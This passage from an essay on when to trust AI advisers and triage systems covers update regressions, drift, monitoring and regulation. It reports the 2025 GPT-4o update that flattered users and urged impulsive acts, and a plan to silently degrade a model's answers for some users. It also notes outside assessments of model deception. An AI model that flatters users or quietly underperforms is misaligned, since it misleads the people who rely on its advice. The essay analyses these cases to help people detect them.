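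In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't measure the quality of decisions, and they cite participants' greater certainty that they had chosen well as evidence that the chatbot helped. This evidence is weak, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more while apparently reducing errors less.

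### When no later event settles the question

Goldman's novice can check a predicted eclipse by waiting for it, but a woman who asks whether she ought to report her brother for tax fraud has no similar event to wait for. If she reports him and he never speaks to her again, she will know what she lost but not whether reporting him was right. The clinic's managers faced the same kind of question when they treated a missed emergency as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent appointment. They can't use discharge letters to check whether 99 was the right number.

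People who need moral advice don't know enough to tell whether an adviser's answers are right. The philosopher Michael Cholbi called this the credentials problem in 2007. Sarah McGrath has similarly argued that nobody can test a moral adviser without relying on moral judgement, whereas anybody can test a weather forecaster by looking outside. Cholbi's *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory. If so, a novice would have to find out who knows it, which seems no easier than judging the adviser's answers.

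Using a respected ethicist's answers as the key doesn't help much. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so someone had to decide which one to trust before training began.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject like this, where only an expert can recognise an expert, a cognitive island. People have to choose their advisers using the same judgement they hope to improve. If their judgement is poor, they will tend to choose advisers who share their mistakes, and then grow more confident in those mistakes. With human advisers, they first have to find someone like-minded, but a sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with whatever view the user brings.

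Some philosophers argue that we can judge moral advisers by how people's lives change after taking their advice, but someone still has to judge which changes are for the better.

### What an adviser's client can still check

Moral advice usually rests partly on facts. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to move his father into a care home because his father would be safer there. The man can look up how often residents fall, and if the claim is false, he can reject that argument without any moral expertise. But he and his sister might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether safety matters more than living at home. The facts could also be true but one-sided, like the considerations Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot raised.

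He can also repeat the question with changes that shouldn't affect the answer. Changing the pronouns or tone in a description of a dispute can reverse a model's verdict, according to a study mentioned in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. PsyPost describes research in which models showed a yes–no bias on moral dilemmas, so their advice could depend on the wording of the question. If two versions of the same question get opposite answers, at least one answer is wrong, and he has reason to lose some confidence in the chatbot even if he can't tell which one.

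Passing this test proves much less, because a chatbot that always sided with the richer person in a dispute would be consistent. Deciding which changes shouldn't matter also takes moral judgement. For example, the research reported in PsyPost treats a preference for inaction over action as a bias, but many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Mara could instead ask whether she endorses the advice on reflection. This covers her values as well as the facts, but it relies on the same judgement she doubts, which the chatbot may already have influenced. She can make the check more demanding by writing down what she wants from work before she asks the chatbot, waiting a few weeks, and then explaining the advice to her sister, who will argue back. If she still endorses it, that is some evidence in its favour, though weaker because she and her sister share many blind spots.

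### Predicting what people prefer

A chatbot might seem to avoid these problems if it knew what people want from life. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested whether a chatbot knows this, using pairs of short life stories that differed in income, work, family, age at death and many other details. They asked roughly 2,900 Americans which life in each pair they would prefer for themselves, and gave GPT-5.4 the same choices.

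Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly, and 68% when it reasoned first. Someone trying to guess which life a stranger would choose would therefore do better to ask GPT-5.4 than another person.

This is partly because people's answers are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair four weeks later, they chose the same story only 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 was much more consistent. After allowing for this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identifies the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. They also estimate that in the average pair, a fifth of people truly prefer the life the majority doesn't, so a model that always followed the majority would be wrong about those people.

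Mara may be one of them, and describing herself to GPT-5.4 may not help. Its predictions didn't noticeably improve when the researchers told it about respondents' age, family and attitudes to money, work and risk. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) also reports that people's choices become less distinctive when AI agents choose for them. Mara's own choice from a month ago would probably predict her preference better than GPT-5.4 could.

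Even a perfect prediction of her preference wouldn't establish what she has most reason to do. She may prefer to stay only because she doesn't know that her employer is about to run out of money. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

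People made a similar mistake in the life-story experiment. Their choices depended partly on which story they read first, which is no reason to prefer one life to another. A perfect predictor of their choices would reproduce this mistake too. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet be certain whether the model recovers people's preferences or their systematic biases.

Preferences still matter, because Mara's reasons depend partly on what she wants from her work. If GPT-5.4 predicts that most people would choose the life she is inclined to turn down, she could usefully ask herself why she wouldn't. But to be the better judge of her reasons, GPT-5.4 would also have to detect when her preference rests on a mistake, and its agreement with thousands of other people's choices isn't evidence that it can.

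## How earned trust lapses after model updates and changed circumstances

Suppose the clinic's managers have tested the triage system properly. It rated 300 adults as able to wait, none of them had an emergency, and staff now follow its ratings for such patients. The test showed that one version of the system was reliable enough for deciding which of the patients who came in during those weeks could wait. It may no longer be reliable enough if the system changes, if circumstances change, or if people start using it for something else.

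### Updates that break right answers

An update can make a system more accurate on average and still spoil some of its right answers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. An update might do this to 1,000 patients (invented figures):

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
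|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, but the new version is wrong about 30 patients whom the old one sorted correctly. Those 30 errors could do disproportionate harm because the nurses have learned which patients the old version tended to get wrong, and they have no reason to watch for mistakes with the others.

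Yan and colleagues studied programs that classify images. Two copies of one program, identical except for the random numbers they started training from, were each right 78.3% of the time but differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences were split equally, swapping one copy for the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy. Even replacing an early program with a far more accurate one turned 3% of the answers from right to wrong. Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version to copy the old one where the old one was right. In one test, this cut these new errors from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, and the overall error rate hardly rose.

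Updating a language model can also break answers it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined updates to small models that anyone can download. On one set of programming problems, the old versions got 43 to 125 answers right, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. Another update changed a model's answer about the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale to the howler monkey. Rechecking only the answers the old version was unsure of would miss some of the broken ones.

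The clinic can find negative flips by running its saved patient records through the new version and comparing the ratings one patient at a time. If 300 correct ratings all stay correct after the update, the rule of three implies that the new version could still be wrong on up to about 1% of the cases the old one rated correctly. The comparison also works only if the new version needs the same information as the old one. If it needs something nobody recorded, the managers have to start collecting cases again.

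### The same name, a different adviser

Mara doesn't choose when her chatbot changes, and she may not hear about it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Anyone who asked it that weekend whether to resign may have got very different advice than they would have a week earlier.

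The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Its scores on standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well. It later called that decision wrong.

The users' response was especially poor evidence here. OpenAI thinks the model became sycophantic partly because a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the model in the trial largely by whether users liked it, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

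Quality can also fall when nobody means to change anything. In April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who answered complaints that Claude had got worse by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and that he couldn't see where drift could come from. In August and September 2025, problems in the equipment and software that run the model made some responses worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug lowered the quality of some of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from August 5 to September 4, and that a second affected several models from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports three bugs in all, with 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 affected at the worst hour. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some replies contained odd characters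 or broken code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal checks didn't catch the faults right away, and that the company identified them only after many users had complained.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

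- From March 4, the tool had the model think less by default, to save time.
- From March 26, a bug made it keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions.
- From April 16, an instruction to be brief lowered its score on one test by 3%.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20. Its own tests and everyday use had not reproduced the problems at first. Developers who used the same models without the tool had no trouble.

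A model's behaviour can change even under a name that the company promises to keep fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used such a name for a Claude model and still recorded changes. One component of the bias it measured fell by half while a related one stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two questions it had previously answered. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a larger change, which Kirgis and colleagues found when they tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

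### A change of habit or a loss of ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first drew wide attention to such changes, and it also shows how measuring them can go wrong. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

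The details suggest that GPT-4's apparent loss of arithmetic skill was a change in how it answered. The researchers had told it to think step by step. The March version did so, in replies that averaged 638 characters, whereas the June version mostly gave a bare answer of about four characters. The June version called nearly all the numbers composite, and half of them were, so it scored about 50%. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. On programming questions, the researchers counted an answer as a failure if the code wouldn't run exactly as delivered, so a change in formatting could be mistaken for a loss of skill. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected at the time that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not a decline in ability.

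They were probably right that the chatbot's habits had changed rather than its abilities, but a user who follows its wrong answer is just as wrong either way. The distinction matters more for the remedy, since a user may be able to get around a change of habit by asking differently.

### When the cases change, or the right answers do

A system that stays exactly the same can still become less reliable through drift, a change in the cases or circumstances it meets. In one kind of drift the mix of cases changes. The overall error rate is an average over groups:

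overall error rate = sum of (each group's share of cases × its error rate)

In the earlier example, small children made up 5% of the patients rated as able to wait. The system had missed an emergency in 10% of those children and 0.4% of the other patients, or 0.88% overall. If a winter virus doubles the children's share to 10%, the overall rate rises to 1.36%. The system then fails the clinic's 1% standard, even though its miss rate within each group hasn't changed.

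In the other kind of drift, the right answer changes while the question stays the same. Suppose the nearest hospital closes its emergency department at night. A man with mild chest pain could safely wait an hour when that hospital was open five minutes away, but perhaps not when the nearest open one is fifty minutes away. He describes the same symptoms and gets the same rating, which is now wrong. Similarly, if Mara's government cuts benefits for people who resign, the best answer to her question may change.

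The managers can adjust for a new mix of patients by putting each group's new share into the formula, as long as they have already measured every group. When the right answers change, their old records are misleading, and they need to collect new outcomes.

A model can lose accuracy gradually as circumstances change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model trained on intensive-care patients admitted in 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For every 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, it missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

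### What went wrong with the Epic sepsis model

People sometimes blame drift for failures that have another cause. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American hospital-records software company, released a model to warn staff about sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. Epic had reported 76% to 83% from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

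HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the hospital stays ended in October 2019, so the pandemic can't explain the failure. Most of it seems to have come from moving the model to new hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives outside test results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher says Epic defined it by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little use to patients. Ordinary drift may also have contributed, but nobody has measured its effect separately.

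The COVID-19 pandemic caused drift in 2020 by changing the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but the remaining patients were sicker, and daily alerts rose by 43%. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alerts off. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been as accurate as the old ones. Even so, hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial infections, and it may not have suited patients with a virus.

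Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which it adjusts to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. False alarms are still common. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

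A warning system can also change the record used to judge it. The researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders is more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates didn't noticeably change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

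### When people start asking for something else

Trust can also outlast its evidence when a user asks a new kind of question, even if neither the system nor the world has changed. Imagine a man who has cooked from a chatbot's recipes for two years and never had a bad dinner. He then asks it whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. His good dinners are almost no evidence that it will answer correctly, since a chatbot that is good at recipes may be bad at drug interactions. The stakes are also higher, so a success rate that is high enough for recipes may be far too low for medicines. And he would have tasted a mistake in a recipe, but he might never connect kidney damage with the chatbot's advice.

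This kind of shift usually happens in small steps, so there is no obvious moment to stop and check. OpenAI missed such a shift among its own users. In its account of the GPT-4o update, it says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen less of even a year earlier and hadn't made a primary focus.

At the clinic, a busy nurse might start to treat "able to wait" as "able to go home". The managers tested whether patients could safely wait for a doctor inside the building, where somebody would notice if they got worse, so they have no evidence about patients who leave. To discourage this, they could have the software prompt the nurse to enter what she or he intends to do with each rating, and they could count how many patients go home without seeing a doctor.

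### How an outsider can detect a changed model

The simplest way to detect a change is to ask the system the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. Some answers will differ even if nothing has changed, because language models generate them partly at random, so a tester first has to measure how often the same version gives different answers to the same question. In Chen's study this happened 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Suppose a system normally changes 5% of its answers when asked again. On 200 questions, a tester should expect about 10 changes, and would see 17 or more by chance only about once in 40 checks. If 30 answers change, the model itself has probably changed.

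The tester should compare individual answers as well as total scores, because an update that breaks 15 answers and repairs 15 others leaves the score unchanged. The questions also have to cover the behaviour that matters, because a quiz about facts could have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Some changes are too rare or selective for any general set of questions to catch. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's plan to make Claude Fable 5 less effective, without switching to another model, when people used it to develop competing frontier models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mara would never have encountered this change, but a researcher working on frontier models might have mistaken the weaker answers for the model's best.

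A second method compares whole collections of text and needs no answer key. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from a reference model and from the service they want to check. They score the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character, and then calculate:

distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

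If replies within each set match in 12 places on average, and replies from different sets also match in 12, the distance is zero. If replies from different sets match in only 8, the distance is 8. To check whether a distance of 8 could be due to chance, a tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the distance is at least that large.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether text from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models differed from that of the models Meta had published. Eleven services produced detectably different text, and one differed from the original about as much as a different company's model did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. With about ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected 77% of changes such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run.

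Later methods are more sensitive or cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services report for each word or part of a word, and can detect a single step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text of the model's replies. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies, because a tiny change in the model can then change which reply is more likely. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind.

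None of these tests shows whether a changed model is worse. In Gao's data, the distance between two services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their programming scores. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test to catch resellers whose "GPT-5" differed from the real one, also warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. And because these tests contact the model directly, they would have missed the Claude Code problems of 2026, which came from the product around the model.

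Mara's chatbot may remember her earlier conversations, which makes it harder to compare its answers before and after an update. She could keep ten questions whose good answers she knows and ask them in fresh conversations with memory turned off. One of them should describe a foolish plan with great enthusiasm. If the chatbot used to object and now congratulates her, it may have become more inclined to flatter her, which a quiz about notice periods wouldn't have revealed.

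### Trusting the maker instead of the model

When a family doctor retires, patients often trust her replacement because they trust the practice. Someone could similarly trust a new model because its developer's earlier ones were good. This is reasonable only if reliability tends to carry over from one version to the next, and the evidence on that is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually write alike, though some generations of GPT did not. But similar wording doesn't guarantee similar accuracy, and Artificial Analysis found that versions of both Gemini and GPT have differed widely in how readily they guess.

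A developer's record of updates can also be evidence, with each update counting as one case. Suppose a good update leaves the clinic's share of missed emergencies at 0.5%, while a bad one raises it to 3%. Managers who adopted every update without checking could expect to stay within their 1% limit only if fewer than one update in five was bad. To show that from the record alone, they would need 14 consecutive updates with no bad ones. At one update every two months, that takes more than two years, and past updates are a good guide only if the supplier keeps working in much the same way. Running saved records through the new version is far quicker.

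It also helps to know whether a developer's claims about earlier versions held up. Outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model gave a pooled result of 0.65, well below what the company had reported. For the second version, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and outside tests found 0.82 to 0.92. The second version's results are a reason to take Epic's next figure more seriously, but not enough reason to skip the local test.

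Promises to do better are weaker evidence. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic said it would introduce more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring. The following spring, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported, although the new faults were different. Both Anthropic and OpenAI did publish detailed accounts of what they had missed. A company that admits its mistakes gives outsiders a record to judge it by, and it would be unreasonable to trust a competitor more because it hasn't disclosed its own.

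Mara has to rely on the developer more than the clinic does, because she has no saved cases to test a new version on. She can read the developer's release notes and find out whether it has withdrawn bad updates quickly. But she needs to know how often updates have made the chatbot's advice about people's lives worse, and nobody has published a record of that.

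## How often to check again, and who can do it

Mara can't look up how often updates spoil a chatbot's advice, but she can work out how fast her confidence should fade under a reasonable guess. Suppose each update has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chatbot's advantage over her own judgement in some domain. If she was certain of that advantage to begin with, she should be 81% confident that it has survived two updates, and only about 53% confident that it has survived six. If h is the chance that an update ends the advantage:

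confidence after n updates = starting confidence × (1 − h)ⁿ

A test rarely leaves anyone certain. If she starts out 95% confident, her confidence should fall to 77% after two updates. The formula also treats all updates alike, though a new model is presumably riskier than a reworded menu.

The clinic could estimate h from its record of past updates, but that would take years.

### When another check is worth its cost

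Schmidt and Blatt argue that a process needs a higher success rate when more is at stake, and the same goes for confidence that an old test still holds. Let G be what the clinic gains between one update and the next by following a system that is still better than its nurses. Let L be what it loses by following one that no longer is. Without a new check, the clinic should keep following the system only if:

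confidence > L / (L + G)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50%, and a clinic that started out certain could go six updates without checking. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 80%, and the clinic could go two updates. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it has to check after every update.

Checks cost money too, so the clinic may not want to check as soon as it could, or wait as long as it could. If a check costs C, the cheapest interval is roughly:

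updates between checks = √(2C / (h × L))

Suppose a check takes $2,000 of staff time and h is still one in ten. If following a worse system would cost the clinic $10,000 between one update and the next, the clinic should check after every second update. If the loss would be $2,500, it should check after every fourth update, and if $50,000, after every update. The clinic should use the stricter of the two limits. Someone also has to put a price on a missed emergency, because no formula can set it.

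### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

The number of cases needed to notice that accuracy has dropped from p₀ to p₁ is about:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is about 70.

The clinic sees about 1,200 patients a month. If staff can establish what was wrong with 1,000 of them, they can collect 70 cases in about two days, plus however long the discharge letters take. If Mara checks one answer a week, she needs 16 months to collect 70. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so her answers would come from different models, some of which no longer exist.

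She could do much better by pooling her checks with other people's. If 70 users of the same chatbot each checked one answer this week, they would have enough cases. A trade union or consumer group could organise this, but it would have to choose the questions in advance, because people who volunteer their own examples tend to send in the most striking mistakes.

Small declines take much longer to find, even for the clinic. If the share of missed emergencies among patients rated as able to wait doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the managers would need about 1,600 such patients to notice. At 27 a day, that would take about eight and a half weeks.

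### Adding up small shortfalls

The managers will want to test every month, and repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If they test a fresh batch of patients each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%, even if nothing has changed. They can lower the yearly chance to 5% by allowing each test a false-alarm chance of only about 0.4%, but then each batch needs about 127 cases instead of 70.

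The cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, suits continuous checking better. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls with each right answer:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for the latest case)

To watch for a drop from 90% to 80%, the managers could keep a running score, adding 6 points for each error and subtracting 1 for each right answer. At 90% accuracy, ten typical cases contain one error and lower the score by 3. At 80%, they contain two errors and raise it by 4. A single bad day has little effect, but a persistent shortfall raises the score until it reaches a limit and sets off an alarm. The score can't go below zero, so months of good results can't offset a later drop in accuracy.

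The managers choose the limit based on how often they can tolerate a false alarm, so they don't need a separate correction for repeated looks. With a limit of 40, a false alarm occurs on average about once every 3,000 cases, or every three months at the clinic. If accuracy drops to 80%, the alarm comes after about 85 cases, which would take less than three days at the clinic but more than a year and a half for Mara.

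The points depend on which failure the managers want to detect. To detect a rise in missed emergencies from 0.5% to 3%, they should add 70 points for each miss and subtract 1 for each patient who waited safely. They can also use these points to judge how alarmed to be by a single mistake. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the latest update was bad. If the first patient it rates as able to wait has an emergency, the chance rises to 40%. If the miss comes after 70 patients who waited safely, the chance is back at about 10%.

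### What should prompt a check

A check every three months will eventually catch almost any change, including unannounced ones, but it can catch them late. If the system's miss rate jumps to 3% at a random moment between two checks, the clinic will rate about 1,200 more patients as able to wait before the next check. About 30 of them will have emergencies that the old system would have caught. With a limit of 150 on the chart for missed emergencies, the alarm would come after about 125 patients rated as able to wait, or about three extra misses.

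A check prompted by an update can be better still, because the clinic can run it before using the new version with any patient. But it depends on someone announcing the update, and suppliers won't notify the clinic of local changes, such as the nearest hospital closing its emergency department at night. A new kind of case also needs its own check, because the old test never covered it.

A surprising error is a reason to retest the system when it reveals a gap in the earlier test. If 0.5% of the patients whom the system rates as able to wait have an emergency, it will miss about one emergency a week at this clinic, so the managers can't repeat the tests after every miss. They should repeat them after a kind of mistake that the tests had seemed to rule out, such as reading a dose in grams as milligrams. Scheduled checks seem best as a backup to the other triggers for retesting.

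### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices plan their updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their likely effects, and how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. The agency reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then update the device without a new application for each change, though the law firm Ballard Spahr notes that this applies only to changes the plan covers.

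A check therefore happens only when the maker plans to change the device. A change in a clinic's patients doesn't prompt one, and the maker's test of a new version needn't include patients like the clinic's. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use and detect drift, but the request doesn't require anyone to do anything.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classifies AI systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. Their providers must state how accurate the systems are, keep them performing consistently throughout their life, and collect data on their performance after release. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider described it in the original one. Organisations that use the systems must follow the provider's instructions for monitoring them and report serious incidents.

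None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Once the rules apply, a clinic will still have to check whether the stated accuracy holds for its own patients and staff. Asking a general chatbot whether to resign isn't one of the listed uses.

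Banks have been rechecking their models for much longer, and their rules have recently become looser. US guidance from 2011 called for a review of each model at least once a year. Three regulators replaced it in April 2026, and the new guidance drops the annual review, according to the consultancy Patomak's summary, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. According to KPMG (2026), another consultancy, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, and how often they revalidate it depends on its purpose, method and any changes to it.

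This makes sense in principle, since the time since the last check is only a rough guide to risk. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance isn't enforceable and doesn't cover generative AI, such as chatbots.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and for agents, which are AI systems that act on their own. It suggests basing controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may need more supervision than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Likewise, the clinic could monitor a system that queues patients automatically more closely than one that makes suggestions to a nurse. The framework covers monitoring and testing, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC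 Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

The most useful idea in the banking rules may be "effective challenge," the Federal Reserve's term for having objective experts examine a model critically throughout its life, with enough influence to get it changed. The guidance also warns that a sound, accurate model can still be risky if people misuse it. Both points apply to any kind of model.

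### Outsiders inside the AI companies

Bank supervision has also inspired a newer kind of check. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and compared the arrangement to having resident bank examiners. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can, however, require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

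Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as sharing evidence and conclusions about the risks of building its models. For example, METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Because the report discloses this, readers know which part of the argument they have to take on trust.

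OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects of the assessments as alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring systems. Some of the assessors have published their own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and to selected internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

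Critics agree with that last point. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

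Mara could learn from these assessments mostly if they find a problem. If Transluce found that a model she uses manipulates people and that OpenAI's tests had missed it, she would have reason to trust its career advice less. She would learn much less from a clean report, because a model can be honest and well supervised and still give poor advice about when to leave a job, and none of the assessors is checking the quality of that advice.

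Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warned, as EconoTimes reports, that testing only a model can miss the effect of the software around it. The clinic's supplier adds its own instructions and screens, so even a thorough assessment of the underlying model wouldn't cover the product the nurses use.

### A routine for one person

Mara can do a useful check in about half an hour. She reuses her ten test questions, all of which the chatbot has answered correctly several times. Since it usually gets them all right, even one wrong answer is informative. If its accuracy on such questions fell to 80%, it would get at least one of the ten wrong 89% of the time. She repeats the test when the company announces a new model or the replies start to sound different, and otherwise every three months. If the chatbot gets one wrong, she asks that question twice more in fresh conversations to see whether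 the mistake was a fluke.

If the chatbot passes, she knows only that nothing obvious has changed on questions she could already answer. On a new subject, such as a lease, she should treat it as untested. She needn't check anything for small questions where mistakes would do little harm and be obvious.

She shouldn't rely on a recent pass when deciding whether to resign, but should check again in the week she makes the decision. She can confirm the notice period and pension figures at their source, ask the current version of the chatbot the question in a new conversation, and discuss its answer with her sister and the former colleague who made the same move. This might take her two evenings, which is little time compared with several years in the wrong job.

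### A routine for an institution

The clinic can afford to check continuously. It should put someone in charge who didn't choose the system and who has the authority to switch it off. That person's routine could be:

1. **Before each update**, run the saved patient records through the new version and compare the ratings one by one. The contract should oblige the supplier to give notice and to keep the old version running until the clinic has finished.
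2. **Every day**, find out what happened to the patients whom the system rated as able to wait, and enter the results on the chart for missed emergencies. The doctors' notes will settle most cases. If a third of the 27 patients need a five-minute phone call, this takes 45 minutes.
3. **Also every day**, have a nurse sort two randomly chosen patients before seeing the system's rating. After about eight months the clinic will have the 470 cases it needs to compare the two again. Without this step it would have nothing to compare the system with.
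4. **When the chart reaches its limit**, go back to the nurses' judgement that same day and look for the cause. With a limit of 150, a false alarm should come only about once every six and a half months.
5. **When a new kind of patient appears or local services change**, have nurses sort the affected patients without the system until it has passed a test on them.
6. **Once a year**, review what the chart can't detect, such as whether staff have begun using the ratings to send people home, and whether a missed emergency is still 99 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent appointment.

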